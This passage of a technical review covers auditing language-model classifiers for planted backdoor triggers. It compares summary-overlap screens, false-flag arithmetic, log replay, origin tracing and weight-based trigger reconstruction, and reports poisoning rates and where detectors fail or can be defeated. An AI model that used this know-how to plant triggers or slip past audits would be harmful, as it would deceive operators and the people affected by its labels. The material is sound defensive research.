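This probably limits the method to certain causes of hidden behaviour. If a keyword list overrides the label after the model has written its summary, the summary will still describe the post accurately. If a classifier has learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate speech, its summary may quote the word and score well. Liu and Zou tested only planted backdoors, so their results don't show how often Groundedness Drift would detect either problem. The signal used in Chain-of-Scrutiny, a contradiction between reasoning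 and label, seems better suited to detecting the keyword list.

Liu and Zou's second method, Unsupported Groundedness, tests whether the evidence the classifier quotes leads to the label it gave. The auditor applies it only to decisions that Groundedness Drift has passed:

1. The auditor asks the classifier for a label and two exact quotations from the text, and discards any quotation that doesn't occur there.
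2. The auditor sends the classifier several shorter inputs: each quotation alone, the quotations together, the text without them, and up to five parts of the text, such as the headline and the opening sentence.
3. The auditor calculates a support score. This is the largest share of quotations that receive any one other label, minus the share that receive the original label.
4. The auditor calculates a document score, the share of the remaining checks that count against the label. A check counts against it if a part of the text or the combined quotations receive a different label, or if the text keeps its label without the quotations.
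5. The auditor converts both scores to percentiles among clean texts with the same label, takes the higher percentile, and flags the decision if it is above a threshold set on those clean texts.

Suppose a classifier labels an article about a tennis match "science/technology" and quotes two sentences in support. The auditor sends each sentence alone, and both receive the label "sports", so the support score is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. Suppose also that four of the article's five parts receive "sports", as do the two quotations combined, and that the article without the quotations keeps the label "science/technology". Six of the seven checks then count against the label, and the document score is about 0.86. A correctly labelled article about tennis would also keep its label without two of its sentences, so that check would count against it too. The percentiles correct for this by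 comparing each article with clean ones.

Liu and Zou tested the method on Qwen news-topic classifiers after manipulating both their labels and their explanations. Groundedness Drift alone ranged from worse than guessing to slightly better, with an AUC between 0.365 and 0.565. At a clean false-positive rate of 10%, it left a residual success rate between 69% and 92%, while Unsupported Groundedness reduced this to between 46.2% and 63.3%. Raising the false-positive rate to 20%, which doubles the number of clean articles sent to reviewers, lowered it only to between 43.4% and 50.6%.

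Screening often failed even when the classifier's answers were properly formatted. When Liu and Zou counted only triggered articles with valid quotations, at a threshold set on the calibration texts, the residual success rate was still between 50% and 68%. A more basic problem is that the compromised classifier supplies the evidence for its own decisions. If it quotes a passage that contains the trigger, the passage alone may well produce the target label, and the auditor will record this as support for the decision. A separate model could judge the evidence independently, but the operator would have to pay for it and measure its mistakes as well.

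With the extra checks, clean articles needed about nine queries on average and at most twelve. On the platform with a million posts a day, screening every post this way would take about nine million queries a day, compared with one million for Groundedness Drift. Liu and Zou therefore reserve the second method for higher-risk inputs, and they don't consider it reliable enough to block anything automatically.

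### Thirty thousand false flags for ten true ones

Even the best results above look different on a real stream of posts. Suppose a detector catches every triggered post and has a clean false-positive rate of 3%. On the platform with a million posts a day, it flags all ten triggered posts and

999,990 × 0.03 ≈ 30,000

posts without a trigger. Only about one flag in 3,000 is a true one. At 30 seconds per flag, reading them all would take 250 hours of work a day.

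The general formula, for a trigger exposure ε, a detector that catches a share D of triggered inputs, and a clean false-positive rate F, is

share of flags that are true = εD / (εD + (1 − ε)F).

The share of flags that are true depends heavily on ε, even for an equally good detector. Liu and Zou's test sets contained 300 triggered and 200 clean texts, so a 3% false-positive rate means six false flags beside nearly 300 true ones, and about 98% of flags are true. On the coffee forum, where ε is 0.2, the share would be 89%, provided the operator had a calibration set without the machine's name. On the platform, the share is 0.03%.

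A better detector on the same scale would hardly change this. AUC is an average over pairs of one triggered and one clean text, so even with an AUC of 0.999, the thousand highest-scoring clean posts in a million could all rank above the ten triggered ones. The result here depends on the very highest clean scores, and a test on 200 clean texts gives almost no information about them.

Raising the threshold has limits too. With 256 calibration texts, the strictest threshold the operator can justify is the highest drift among them. A new clean text would exceed it about once in 257 times, which still produces nearly 4,000 false flags a day. To cut false flags to ten a day, the operator would need a clean false-positive rate of 0.001%, and confirming that rate takes about 300,000 clean texts with no flags. Word overlap also produces many ties. If thousands of harmless posts have a drift of exactly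 1, no threshold can separate them from a triggered post with the same score.

Requiring two detectors to flag a post would remove more false flags. If Groundedness Drift flags 3% of clean posts, ONION flags 5% and their errors are independent, both flag only 0.15%, or 1,500 a day. But the combination catches only triggers that both can detect, and the table suggests that ONION misses most triggers.

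Reviewers might still find the flagged posts worth reading for ordinary mistakes. A classifier that mislabels a post may also summarise it badly, so the 30,000 flagged posts could have a higher error rate than the rest. An operator could check by having people label 300 flagged posts and 300 unflagged ones. If the classifier had mislabelled 25% of the flagged posts and 10% of the others, the screen would be a useful quality check even if it never helped anyone find a trigger.

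The harm from a false flag depends on what the operator does with the flagged post. Reviewing it after publication takes only the reviewer's time. Holding each flagged post until someone reads it delays 30,000 harmless posts a day, and blocking flagged posts automatically suppresses those 30,000. Liu and Zou advise against automatic blocking and recommend human review, a right of appeal, regular recalibration and restricted access to the audit's scores.

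### Grouping flags before anyone reads them

A team that can review 300 flags a day, chosen at random from 30,000, will see a triggered post about once every ten days. The reviewer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake and correct the label. Examining the flags together is more informative, because the triggered posts have something in common and most false flags do not.

Suppose the trigger is a rare word that appears in ten posts a day, all of which the detector flags. For a harmless word that also appears in ten posts a day, the detector would flag 0.3 of them on average. If false flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least six of the ten is about 1 in 7 million. Even among 100,000 harmless words of that frequency, the operator would expect to see this about once in 70 days. Someone can therefore read a short list of words whose posts the detector flags far more often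 than usual, instead of reading 30,000 posts.

Grouping flags works even with a mediocre detector. If the detector catches only half of triggered posts, as in Liu and Zou's worst combination, it will flag at least six of the ten daily posts containing the trigger word on about 38% of days. Over a week, it will flag about 35 of the 70 posts containing the word, compared with about two for an equally common harmless word. Grouping flags also doesn't require the operator to know any correct labels, unlike the earlier method of looking for words that misclassified posts share.

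False flags aren't independent in practice. If many people post lines from the same song, the classifier may summarise each post as "song lyrics", which shares no words with the lyrics. The detector will then flag all these posts, and every unusual word in the song will look like a trigger. Posts in another language could cause the same problem if the classifier summarises them in English. The operator can remove many of these groups of false flags by comparing each post only with others of similar length, language and type. It should also merge near-identical posts before counting, so that copies of one message count only once.

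The paired tests described in the previous section can check the remaining candidates. At 60 queries each, a hundred candidates would take 6,000 queries. The tests would rule out the song, since adding a line from it to other posts wouldn't change their labels. If they confirmed a real trigger word, the operator could then search for it in older posts, including those the detector missed.

Single words are the easiest feature to count, but the operator can also group flags by account, hour of posting, or the links and names in the posts. Someone who uses a backdoor from a handful of accounts might be easier to find by account than by vocabulary. A trigger that combines two common words is harder to find, because there are far more pairs than single words and many pairs will look unusual by chance. For a trigger based on style, the operator has to guess which features to measure, such as formality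 or sentence length. If ten triggered posts a day share only a slightly formal tone, the operator won't be able to tell their flags from those of thousands of other formal posts.

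## Auditing ticket routing and low-resource annotation with few checked examples

Liu and Zou set thresholds using 256 texts, about 64 for each of four news topics. A support desk with 40 queues would have about six tickets per queue in a set of that size, and a team labelling Yoruba sentences may have only a few dozen checked examples in total. Liu and Zou mention ticket routing and annotation from a few labelled examples as uses for classifiers of this kind, but they did not test their method on either.

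### How often language models misroute tickets

An auditor needs to know how often a routing classifier makes ordinary mistakes, and published rates vary widely. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of 150 intents, such as asking for an account balance, and 5,500 requests to sort. Without any examples, the model chose correctly 88.5% of the time, about as often as a smaller model fine-tuned on 15,250 labelled requests. It also recognised 85.6% of the requests that fitted no intent, compared with 58.1% for the fine-tuned model.

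Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, gave the same model 1,000 IT tickets and only eight categories. It classified 36.0% correctly without examples and 47.7% with three examples per category, the best result among the four language models Gupta prompted. A small model fine-tuned on 33,486 tickets reached 87.9%. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, prompted OpenAI models and got about 40% on tickets from the same collection and about 29% on English and German customer-support tickets with ten queues.

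A short list of labels can be harder to apply than a long one. A request for an account balance matches the name of its intent, but the meaning of "Internal Project" or "Miscellaneous" depends on how one organisation's staff use the label. Gupta's prompts did not define the categories, and Gupta accepts that this explains part of the gap. Definitions or a stronger model might raise the accuracy considerably. An auditor should therefore measure the error rate on the desk's own tickets rather than rely on one from a benchmark. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a company with a far longer list of about 250 customer intents, some of them hard to tell apart.

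In seven of Gupta's eight combinations of model and prompt, the most common confusion sent tickets to "Miscellaneous". A trigger that sent tickets to a catch-all queue would be hard to distinguish from these errors, while one that sent them to "Purchase" should be easier to notice.

### Six tickets per queue

Suppose the auditor has *n* clean tickets from one queue and uses the highest drift among them as the alarm threshold. (Drift is the Groundedness Drift score, which is high when the classifier's summary shares few words with the text.) A new clean ticket is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so if there are no ties,

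chance of a false flag = 1 / (n + 1).

With six tickets this is 1/7, or about 14%, and any lower threshold would flag even more clean tickets. Reaching 5% takes 19 tickets.

Conformal prediction methods use calibration examples to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. The general rule, given by Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, is that each class needs at least (1/α) − 1 examples for an error rate α. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite, so a screen that followed this rule would never flag anything in a queue with six tickets. Liu and Zou instead give a label its own threshold as soon as it has four texts, at which point the expected false-positive rate on clean tickets is at least 20%.

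Nineteen tickets are a bare minimum, because the 5% is only an average over calibration sets. The chance that a particular queue's true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%, so the auditor should expect about five of the 40 queues to exceed it. With 100 tickets per queue and the fifth-highest score as the threshold, about one queue would be expected to exceed 10%.

| Choice | Calibration tickets | Error it invites |
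|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each queue | About 6 per queue | About 14% false flags instead of 5% |
| One threshold for all queues | 256 together | Too many flags in some queues and too few in others |
| Eight groups of similar queues | About 32 per group | The right rate for the group but not for each queue in it |
| More tickets | 760 for the minimum, 4,000 for 100 per queue | Triggered tickets may get into the calibration set |

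Ding and colleagues set a single threshold so that an image classifier's list of likely labels would include the correct label for 90% of photographs. The list included it for 89.8% of photographs overall, but for 50.8% of those of water jugs and 99.2% of those of flamingos. A single threshold for screening tickets could also work better for some queues than others. If summaries of password requests nearly always repeat the customer's words, a threshold loose enough for the other queues would let through a triggered password request with a moderately odd summary.

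Their remedy is to group classes whose scores have similar distributions and set one threshold per group. They use separate examples for forming the groups and for setting the thresholds, and classes too rare to group get the global threshold. For a 5% error rate, a class is too rare if it has fewer than 19 examples in the part used for grouping. With six tickets per queue, all 40 queues would be too rare and would get the global threshold.

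The auditor would have to group the queues by judgement instead, for example putting all the hardware queues together. A group of five equally busy queues could then have a false-positive rate of 5% overall while four of them had 2% and the fifth had 17%. As a compromise, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, set each class's threshold partway between the global threshold and the class-specific one. Both papers report experiments on images, so it is an inference that their methods would work for ticket queues.

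Collecting more tickets doesn't require knowing their correct queues. The screen groups tickets by the queue the classifier chose, so the auditor can draw 19 from each queue in the logs. But a trigger concentrates the tickets that contain it in its target queue, so the sample may include some of them. Suppose a desk gets 10,000 tickets a day, and five contain a trigger that sends them to a queue that otherwise gets 15. A quarter of that queue's tickets then contain the trigger, and 19 tickets drawn from it have a 99.6% chance of including at least one. If triggered tickets have the highest drift, one of them will set the threshold and the screen will pass most of the others.

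Someone therefore has to read the calibration tickets from small queues and remove any that don't belong there. This reading alone could reveal the trigger, because about five of the 19 tickets would contain it. On the moderation platform, by comparison, only about one flag in 3,000 was true. Reading the tickets would work less well if the classifier also sent many other tickets to that queue by mistake.

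### Evidence already in the routing records

When staff move a misrouted ticket, the record shows both the classifier's choice and a better one, so the auditor doesn't have to label anything. Ordinary errors often occur between particular pairs of queues. For example, one of Gupta's simpler classifiers most often sent "HR Support" tickets to "Hardware". A trigger with a single target label should instead lead staff to move tickets out of one queue and into many others. A catch-all queue produces the same pattern without any trigger, so the auditor also has to look for something the moved tickets share, such as a product code, and then run a paired test on it.

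The number of reassignments is a biased measure of the classifier's errors. It misses tickets that the wrong team kept and solved, and it includes tickets that moved for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that finding the right team at Microsoft can take several rounds of discussion because the systems are so complex. A product that depends on three teams could therefore have a high reassignment rate even if the classifier always made the best available choice.

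Reopened tickets are harder to interpret, because a customer may reopen a ticket when the wrong team answered it or when the right team answered it badly. Customers who give up leave no record, and there may be many of them in a queue that staff read only on Fridays.

Delays are even weaker evidence, because they also depend on the order in which staff handle tickets. In a simulated service desk, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) changed that order but not the classifier. The share of tickets answered on time changed, although label accuracy stayed essentially the same. When staff took tickets in order of arrival, late answers were concentrated among the most urgent tickets. An auditor who saw those delays might wrongly suspect that the classifier was misrouting urgent tickets.

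Some desks let the classifier pass uncertain tickets to a person, whose decisions also serve as free labels. Gupta considers a case where a wrong route costs five times as much as human sorting, so automatic routing is worthwhile only when the label has at least an 80% chance of being right. Under this rule, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent all 1,000 tickets to a person, and the eighth sent 981. With a better classifier, the labels would cover only the difficult tickets. They would probably leave out triggered ones, because a trigger that works almost every time is likely to make the classifier confident.

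Auditors can estimate how many routing errors the records miss by checking a small random sample of the tickets that staff didn't move. Suppose staff move 800 of 10,000 tickets in a week, and the auditor reads a random 200 of the other 9,200. If 12 of the 200 went to the wrong queue, the records are missing about 550 errors. The auditor can then check which queues those 12 went to, because a trigger could easily go unnoticed in a queue whose staff rarely move tickets.

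### How reliable the labels are in low-resource languages

In an annotation project for a low-resource language (one with little text for training models), no staff later read each sentence and correct its label, so the team has to measure label quality directly. The closest recent measurements come from tasks other than classifying whole texts, and their results vary by language.

*Universal NER v2* (2026) gave three language models the same guidelines that human annotators used to mark names of people, places and organisations. The models did worse than people overall, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from strong on a Greek dataset to low on a Czech one. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers as judges of tutoring answers in ten African languages, using 100 samples. The model usually gave lower scores than the speakers did, with larger discrepancies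 in some languages, including Yoruba and Zulu.

Human labels aren't always a reliable reference either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured agreement on errors in translations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement stayed well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, particularly in low-resource languages. For some language pairs, agreement was higher between models and people than among people. The paper warns against concluding that models can replace human annotators there, because the human labels were unreliable.

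The same difficulty can arise in English. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found too little agreement on evaluative language to train a classifier on either human or machine labels. Unclear guidelines may have contributed, and none of the human annotators was a native speaker. A team with a few dozen checked Yoruba sentences should therefore have a second speaker label them independently before treating them as correct.

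### How label errors change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the conclusions researchers would draw from machine labels with those they would draw from the original labels. It used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

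Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and with small models about half were. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying political ideology. It was highest, at almost 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. More accurate labels reduced the risk, but accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in it, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Models that did better at a task led to fewer wrong conclusions, so the risk is probably higher in languages where models do worse, though this is an inference.

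### Correcting an average with a human-labelled subset

A team can correct an average if people label a random subset of the texts. The simplest version is

corrected share = machine share in all texts + (human share − machine share) in the subset.

Suppose a classifier labels 15% of 100,000 Yoruba sentences "hostile", and Yoruba speakers label a random sample of 400. In that sample, the classifier wrongly labels 16 sentences hostile and misses four that are. Its 15% figure is therefore too high by 12/400, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 12%, but with a margin of about 3.2 points. Matching the smaller margin without the classifier's labels would take about 860 human labels.

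The subset has to be random. If the speakers had labelled only the sentences they found interesting, the classifier's errors there might not resemble its errors elsewhere. The gain also depends on how accurate the classifier is. If it disagreed with the speakers on 44 of the 400 sentences instead of 20, the margin would be about as wide as with human labels alone.

Baumann and colleagues tested more elaborate corrections of this kind, which reduced false positives (differences that aren't real) to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers combined human and machine labels without a correction.

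None of this removes a rare conditional error from the dataset. Suppose ten of the 100,000 sentences name a certain candidate, and the name makes the classifier return "not hostile" every time. The random subset has about a 4% chance of including any of them. The corrected average is still sound, because ten sentences can change it by at most 0.01 percentage points. But the correction doesn't change the labels in the file, so someone who later uses them to measure hostility towards this candidate will get zero, even if all ten sentences are hostile.

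A model trained on the file might also learn to associate the name with the label "not hostile". No study cited above tests whether ten sentences would be enough to cause this. Liu and Zou altered 10% of the training examples to plant their backdoors, while ten sentences are 0.01% of this dataset. But if a later team trained a classifier on only the 200 sentences that mention any candidate, those ten would make up 5% of its data.

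The team can reduce this risk with little work when the rare feature is a name. It can list the names that occur in only a few sentences, look for those whose sentences all have the same label, and have a speaker of the language read those sentences. This check would miss a trigger based on style. The team should also mark in the published file which labels came from people, so that later users know which ones to check.

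### What fails when an English method meets Swahili

Groundedness Drift relies on shared words, but a classifier prompted in English may summarise a Swahili text in English. For example, "Government closed hospital road" is an accurate summary of "Serikali imefunga barabara ya hospitali" ("The government has closed the road to the hospital"), but the two share no words, since "hospital" and "hospitali" don't match exactly. The summary's drift is therefore 1, the same as for an unrelated summary. Names such as "Nairobi" would match, so the score would mostly reflect how many names a text contained.

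The result then depends on which texts were used to set the threshold. A threshold set on English texts would flag nearly every Swahili text. A threshold set on Swahili texts would probably be 1, the highest possible drift, and the screen would flag nothing because it flags only scores above the threshold. The second failure is more dangerous because a false-positive rate of zero looks like good performance.

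Asking for the summary in Swahili would help, but it would create other problems. An English list of words to ignore would not remove Swahili ones such as "ya" ("of") and "na" ("and"). An irrelevant summary would then share a few words with almost any text, which would lower its drift and help a triggered text pass. Swahili verbs may also give an accurate summary a high drift, because forms such as "imefunga" ("it has closed") and "walifunga" ("they closed") contain the same verb but don't match as words.

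Spelling also adds noise, because many people type Yoruba without the accents and dots under letters that distinguish words. If the classifier writes "ọkọ̀" (vehicle) in its summary and the post has "oko", the method finds no match. Removing the marks from both would fix this, but "ọkọ̀" would then also match posts that use "oko" to mean "farm".

The auditor could instead translate each text into English and compare the summary with the translation. The classifier would still receive the original text, so the trigger would still work, but a poor translation would raise the drift of clean texts. ONION, the detector that looks for improbable words, has a related weakness, because a language model trained on little Yoruba may assign low probability to many ordinary Yoruba words. These are predictions from how the methods work, and an auditor should check them on a few dozen texts before relying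 on either method.

The calibration problem also gets worse when tickets come in several languages. A desk with 40 queues and three languages has 120 combinations, so 256 tickets average about two per combination. Language probably affects word overlap more than the queue does, so pooling tickets across queues would be better than pooling them across languages.

Finding reviewers may be the hardest part. For translations involving African languages, *SSA-COMET* (2025) selected two evaluators per language pair and required, among other things, that they agree with each other more than 80% of the time. Agreement was still weaker for English–Igbo and English–Zulu, and the team had to filter out low-quality labels. In the earlier example of labelling hostile sentences, two people who agreed on only 80% of the 400 sentences would disagree on 80. The correction in that example depended on 20 disagreements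 between people and the classifier, so a different reviewer could have changed its size or even its direction.

Paired tests should transfer better, because they don't depend on word lists or summaries, and a Yoruba speaker would only have to check that both versions of each sentence sound natural. If a team has one speaker for one afternoon and a suspicious name to test, checking 30 pairs is probably more useful than labelling 60 more random sentences.

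## What scores, logs, training data and model weights add

An auditor who sees only labels can confirm a candidate trigger, but may never find one and can't establish where it came from. Scores can show that a word moves a text towards a label even when the label doesn't change, and logs can contain a trigger phrase that nobody suspected. Change records and training data are the best evidence of a trigger's origin. An auditor who has the model's weights can sometimes work out the trigger directly.

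### Movement before a label flips

Suppose a moderation classifier gives a threat a 99.9% probability of being a violation. Adding either "harbour" or "refund" lowers this to about 99%, and adding both lowers it to 5%. An auditor who receives only labels sees no change from either word alone and has to test pairs. With scores, the auditor can test 50,000 single words, find the two that lower the probability more than control words do, and try them together. Small changes near 100% are easier to compare as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which fall from 6.9 to 4.6 when the probability drops from 99.9% to 99%. A service that rounds probabilities to one decimal place would hide this change, because it would report both 0.999 and 0.99 as 1.0.

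This shortcut works only if part of a trigger has some effect by itself, which is often true of planted backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give a fixed response to a five-token trigger, then tried random selections of those tokens. A single token produced the response about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters, but Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

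Ordinary words can raise a classifier's score for the target label more than a word from the trigger does. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small classifier of film reviews, with "positive" as the target label. They added single tokens to negative reviews and ranked about 30,000 of them by how much they raised the classifier's score for "positive". "Seriously" ranked 830th, raising the average probability of "positive" to about 10%, while the top-ranked token, "Effective", raised it to about 38%. A detector based on this kind of score also flagged all ten clean models in each of two experiments. Scores are therefore more useful for checking a candidate trigger than for picking one from a long list, at least when many ordinary words legitimately suggest the target label.

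### Replaying the logs through a second model

Logs contain the texts that people sent, including triggered ones that an auditor might not think to write. The auditor can search them without labelling anything by hand, by giving the logged inputs and the same instructions to a second model and keeping the cases where its label differs from the one in the log. The auditor then looks for phrases that are much more common in those cases than in the rest of the log.

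Suppose a support desk logs 50,000 tickets in a week, and the second model disagrees with 5,000 of the recorded labels. Most of these are ordinary mistakes by one model or the other. But "bought in Leeds" appears in 12 tickets, and the models disagree on ten of them. At a disagreement rate of 10%, an unrelated phrase in 12 tickets would have 1.2 disagreements on average. The chance of at least ten is

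66 × 0.1^10 × 0.9^2 + 12 × 0.1^11 × 0.9 + 0.1^12 ≈ 0.0000000055.

Among 100,000 phrases of the same frequency, the expected number with a result this extreme is about 0.0005. The labels are also suspicious if all ten tickets in the log went to "general feedback" while the second model sends them to five different queues.

However, disagreements cluster by subject, as a detector's false flags do. If a new shop in Leeds produced confusing tickets, the models might disagree on half of them. A phrase that appeared in 12 of those tickets would then have about a 2% chance of at least ten disagreements, even if it had no effect. Auditors therefore still need to run a paired test on the phrase.

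A second model fine-tuned on the same data may have learned the same trigger, and would then agree with every wrong label. A prompted model from another developer is safer, though it may share common shortcuts, such as treating the names of groups as a sign of hate speech. Replay also works less well when the target label is "no violation", because most posts deserve that label and only the rule-breaking ones would produce a disagreement. Appeals can supply a human decision in place of the second model's label, but only for cases that somebody challenged.

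If the log stores the output of every component, the auditor can see whether the language model, the threshold or a keyword list produced the final label. Once a paired test has confirmed that a phrase triggers the behaviour, the auditor can use the log to count the tickets affected and find out whose they were and when the behaviour began.

### Tracing the origin

The date a behaviour began is often the best clue to its origin. Suppose the operator has kept 64 successive configurations and the latest one has the behaviour. The auditor can find the first affected configuration in six steps by testing the middle one and halving the range each time, provided nobody removed the behaviour and later restored it. If the change record for that configuration shows that a named employee added the phrase to a keyword list for a stated reason, the auditor may not need to look further.

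If the behaviour began with a new training run, the auditor can search the training data for the phrase and count the labels, sources and dates of the examples that contain it. Suppose the phrase appears in 200 of 40,000 examples, and all 200 are labelled "no violation", compared with 60% of all examples. The classifier probably learned the behaviour from these 200. If 30 annotators labelled them over a year, an accidental shortcut is likely. If one account added all of them in an afternoon, deliberate planting becomes more plausible. An auditor who judged such a batch to be 50 times as likely under planting as under an accident would raise the odds of planting from, say, 1:100 to 1:2, which paired tests could not have justified.

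Checking training data for wrong labels can miss a backdoor. Some of the backdoors that Li and colleagues planted came from correctly labelled examples. A trigger can also need few altered examples. In the film-review classifier, a poisoning rate of 0.5% produced a trigger that always worked, and accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean model. Even an obviously planted batch doesn't prove that the operator knew about it, since Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone can include poisoned data by accident.

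The operator's records may also cover only its own work on the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that many organisations build on models from other suppliers and can't inspect the original training data. Their paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that a US intelligence research agency started in 2020 to detect hidden triggers in AI models. TrojAI concentrated on methods for inspecting a model after training because of such gaps.

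### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

With the weights, an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger one word at a time. For a text classifier, trigger reconstruction works roughly as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a possible target label and collects some clean texts that should receive other labels.
2. The auditor adds an extra word to each text, represented as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary.
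3. The auditor uses the model's weights to calculate which small change to the mixture would push the texts furthest towards the target label, makes that change and repeats the calculation.
4. The auditor gradually forces the mixture towards a single word, then tests that word in ordinary text.
5. The auditor repeats the search for each label. A label that one short phrase can produce on almost any text is suspicious.

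The method can adjust the mixture gradually. In TrojAI's competitions, a method of this kind called PICCOLO separated backdoored text models from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.9. The test covered 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. A related method, DBS, produced triggers accurate enough to help repair models, and the repair reduced the success rate of the planted triggers from 98.7% to 5.8%.

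Reese and colleagues also report clear failures. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models and became much less effective on large ones. Methods developed for images often failed on text. No team could remove a trigger and be sure nothing remained. The report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

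BAIT, the winning method in TrojAI's two rounds on large language models, reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger. It relies on the first word of a planted response making the next words very likely. A classifier's response may be a single label with no next word, so BAIT's advantage probably doesn't carry over to classifiers.

CSO-LLM is for language models used as classifiers. It addresses the problem that words such as "Effective" hide the real trigger. For each candidate phrase z and possible target label, Li and colleagues calculate

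J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

and look for the lowest value. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it falls as the phrase pushes texts towards the target label. C is higher when the phrase changes the model's internal activity in the direction of genuine texts with that label, and λ sets the size of this penalty. "Effective" gets a large penalty because it makes the internal activity more like that for a genuine positive review. "Seriously" gets a much smaller one, which moved it from 830th place to second.

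The full search keeps the best 20 single words, tries adding other words to them, and continues until a longer phrase improves J by less than 5%. With a seven-label classifier built on Qwen3-4B, it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger words across 20 models with the three-word trigger. It took about 23 hours per model on one graphics processor, even for a smaller model with only two labels. A faster version took 20 minutes but couldn't identify the trigger.

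Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the model gives it little attention weight while processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the response differs from the usual one. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions. If the planted response is fixed, the scanner flags the model when a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

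According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model through an API, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A classifier's target label is a fixed response, but a moderation classifier already returns "no violation" for most posts, so identical answers to different posts would be a weak warning sign. The researchers didn't test classifiers, and an auditor would probably have to adapt the last step, for example by running it only on posts that blatantly break the rules.

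Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. This raw value, σ, is misleading because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect similar tokens. Even two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures a handful of clean versions and calculates

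z = (σ − average σ for clean versions) / standard deviation for clean versions.

The method reports the word or word fragment with the highest z in any examined layer. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The auditor could use "ledger" as a candidate for paired tests. The method requires the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It doesn't work on a classifier made from an unmodified model and a prompt, because there is no difference in weights to examine.

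The table gives results for triggers planted by the researchers.

| Method | Models | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, full search | Qwen3-4B, seven question topics | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, full search | Flan-T5-small, film reviews | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| PICCOLO, tested by Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, seven question topics | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
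| PICCOLO, tested by Li and colleagues | Flan-T5-small, film reviews | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters, fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Method by Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14, with part of the trigger named | 0 of 6 (2 of 6 before a correction) |

PICCOLO's results on Qwen3-4B suggest that a good score in TrojAI may not carry over to a newer model and a task with more labels. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and counts a detection only if it identifies the right target label. The false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. With zero flags among 13, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Khilar's two false alarms came from clean models trained at a different learning rate, and disappeared after the method was adjusted for the overall size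 of the weight changes. The 14 successes involve only six trigger phrases, one artificial task and models of less than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models of 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed phrases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on a model revealing its trigger in the text it generates, so they generated 512 texts to see whether this one would. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. They used one generation setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so the result tests the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner. *Discovering Backdoor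 Triggers* describes methods that reconstructed meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

A party who knows which detector an auditor will use can defeat some of these methods.

A successful scan also doesn't show whether a trigger was planted deliberately. TrojAI found that models can learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data, which its report calls "natural trojans". Signs of a trigger inside the model don't necessarily show what causes the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An auditor should therefore treat a scanner's output as a candidate and confirm it on the complete classifier.

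### Estimating failures too rare to sample

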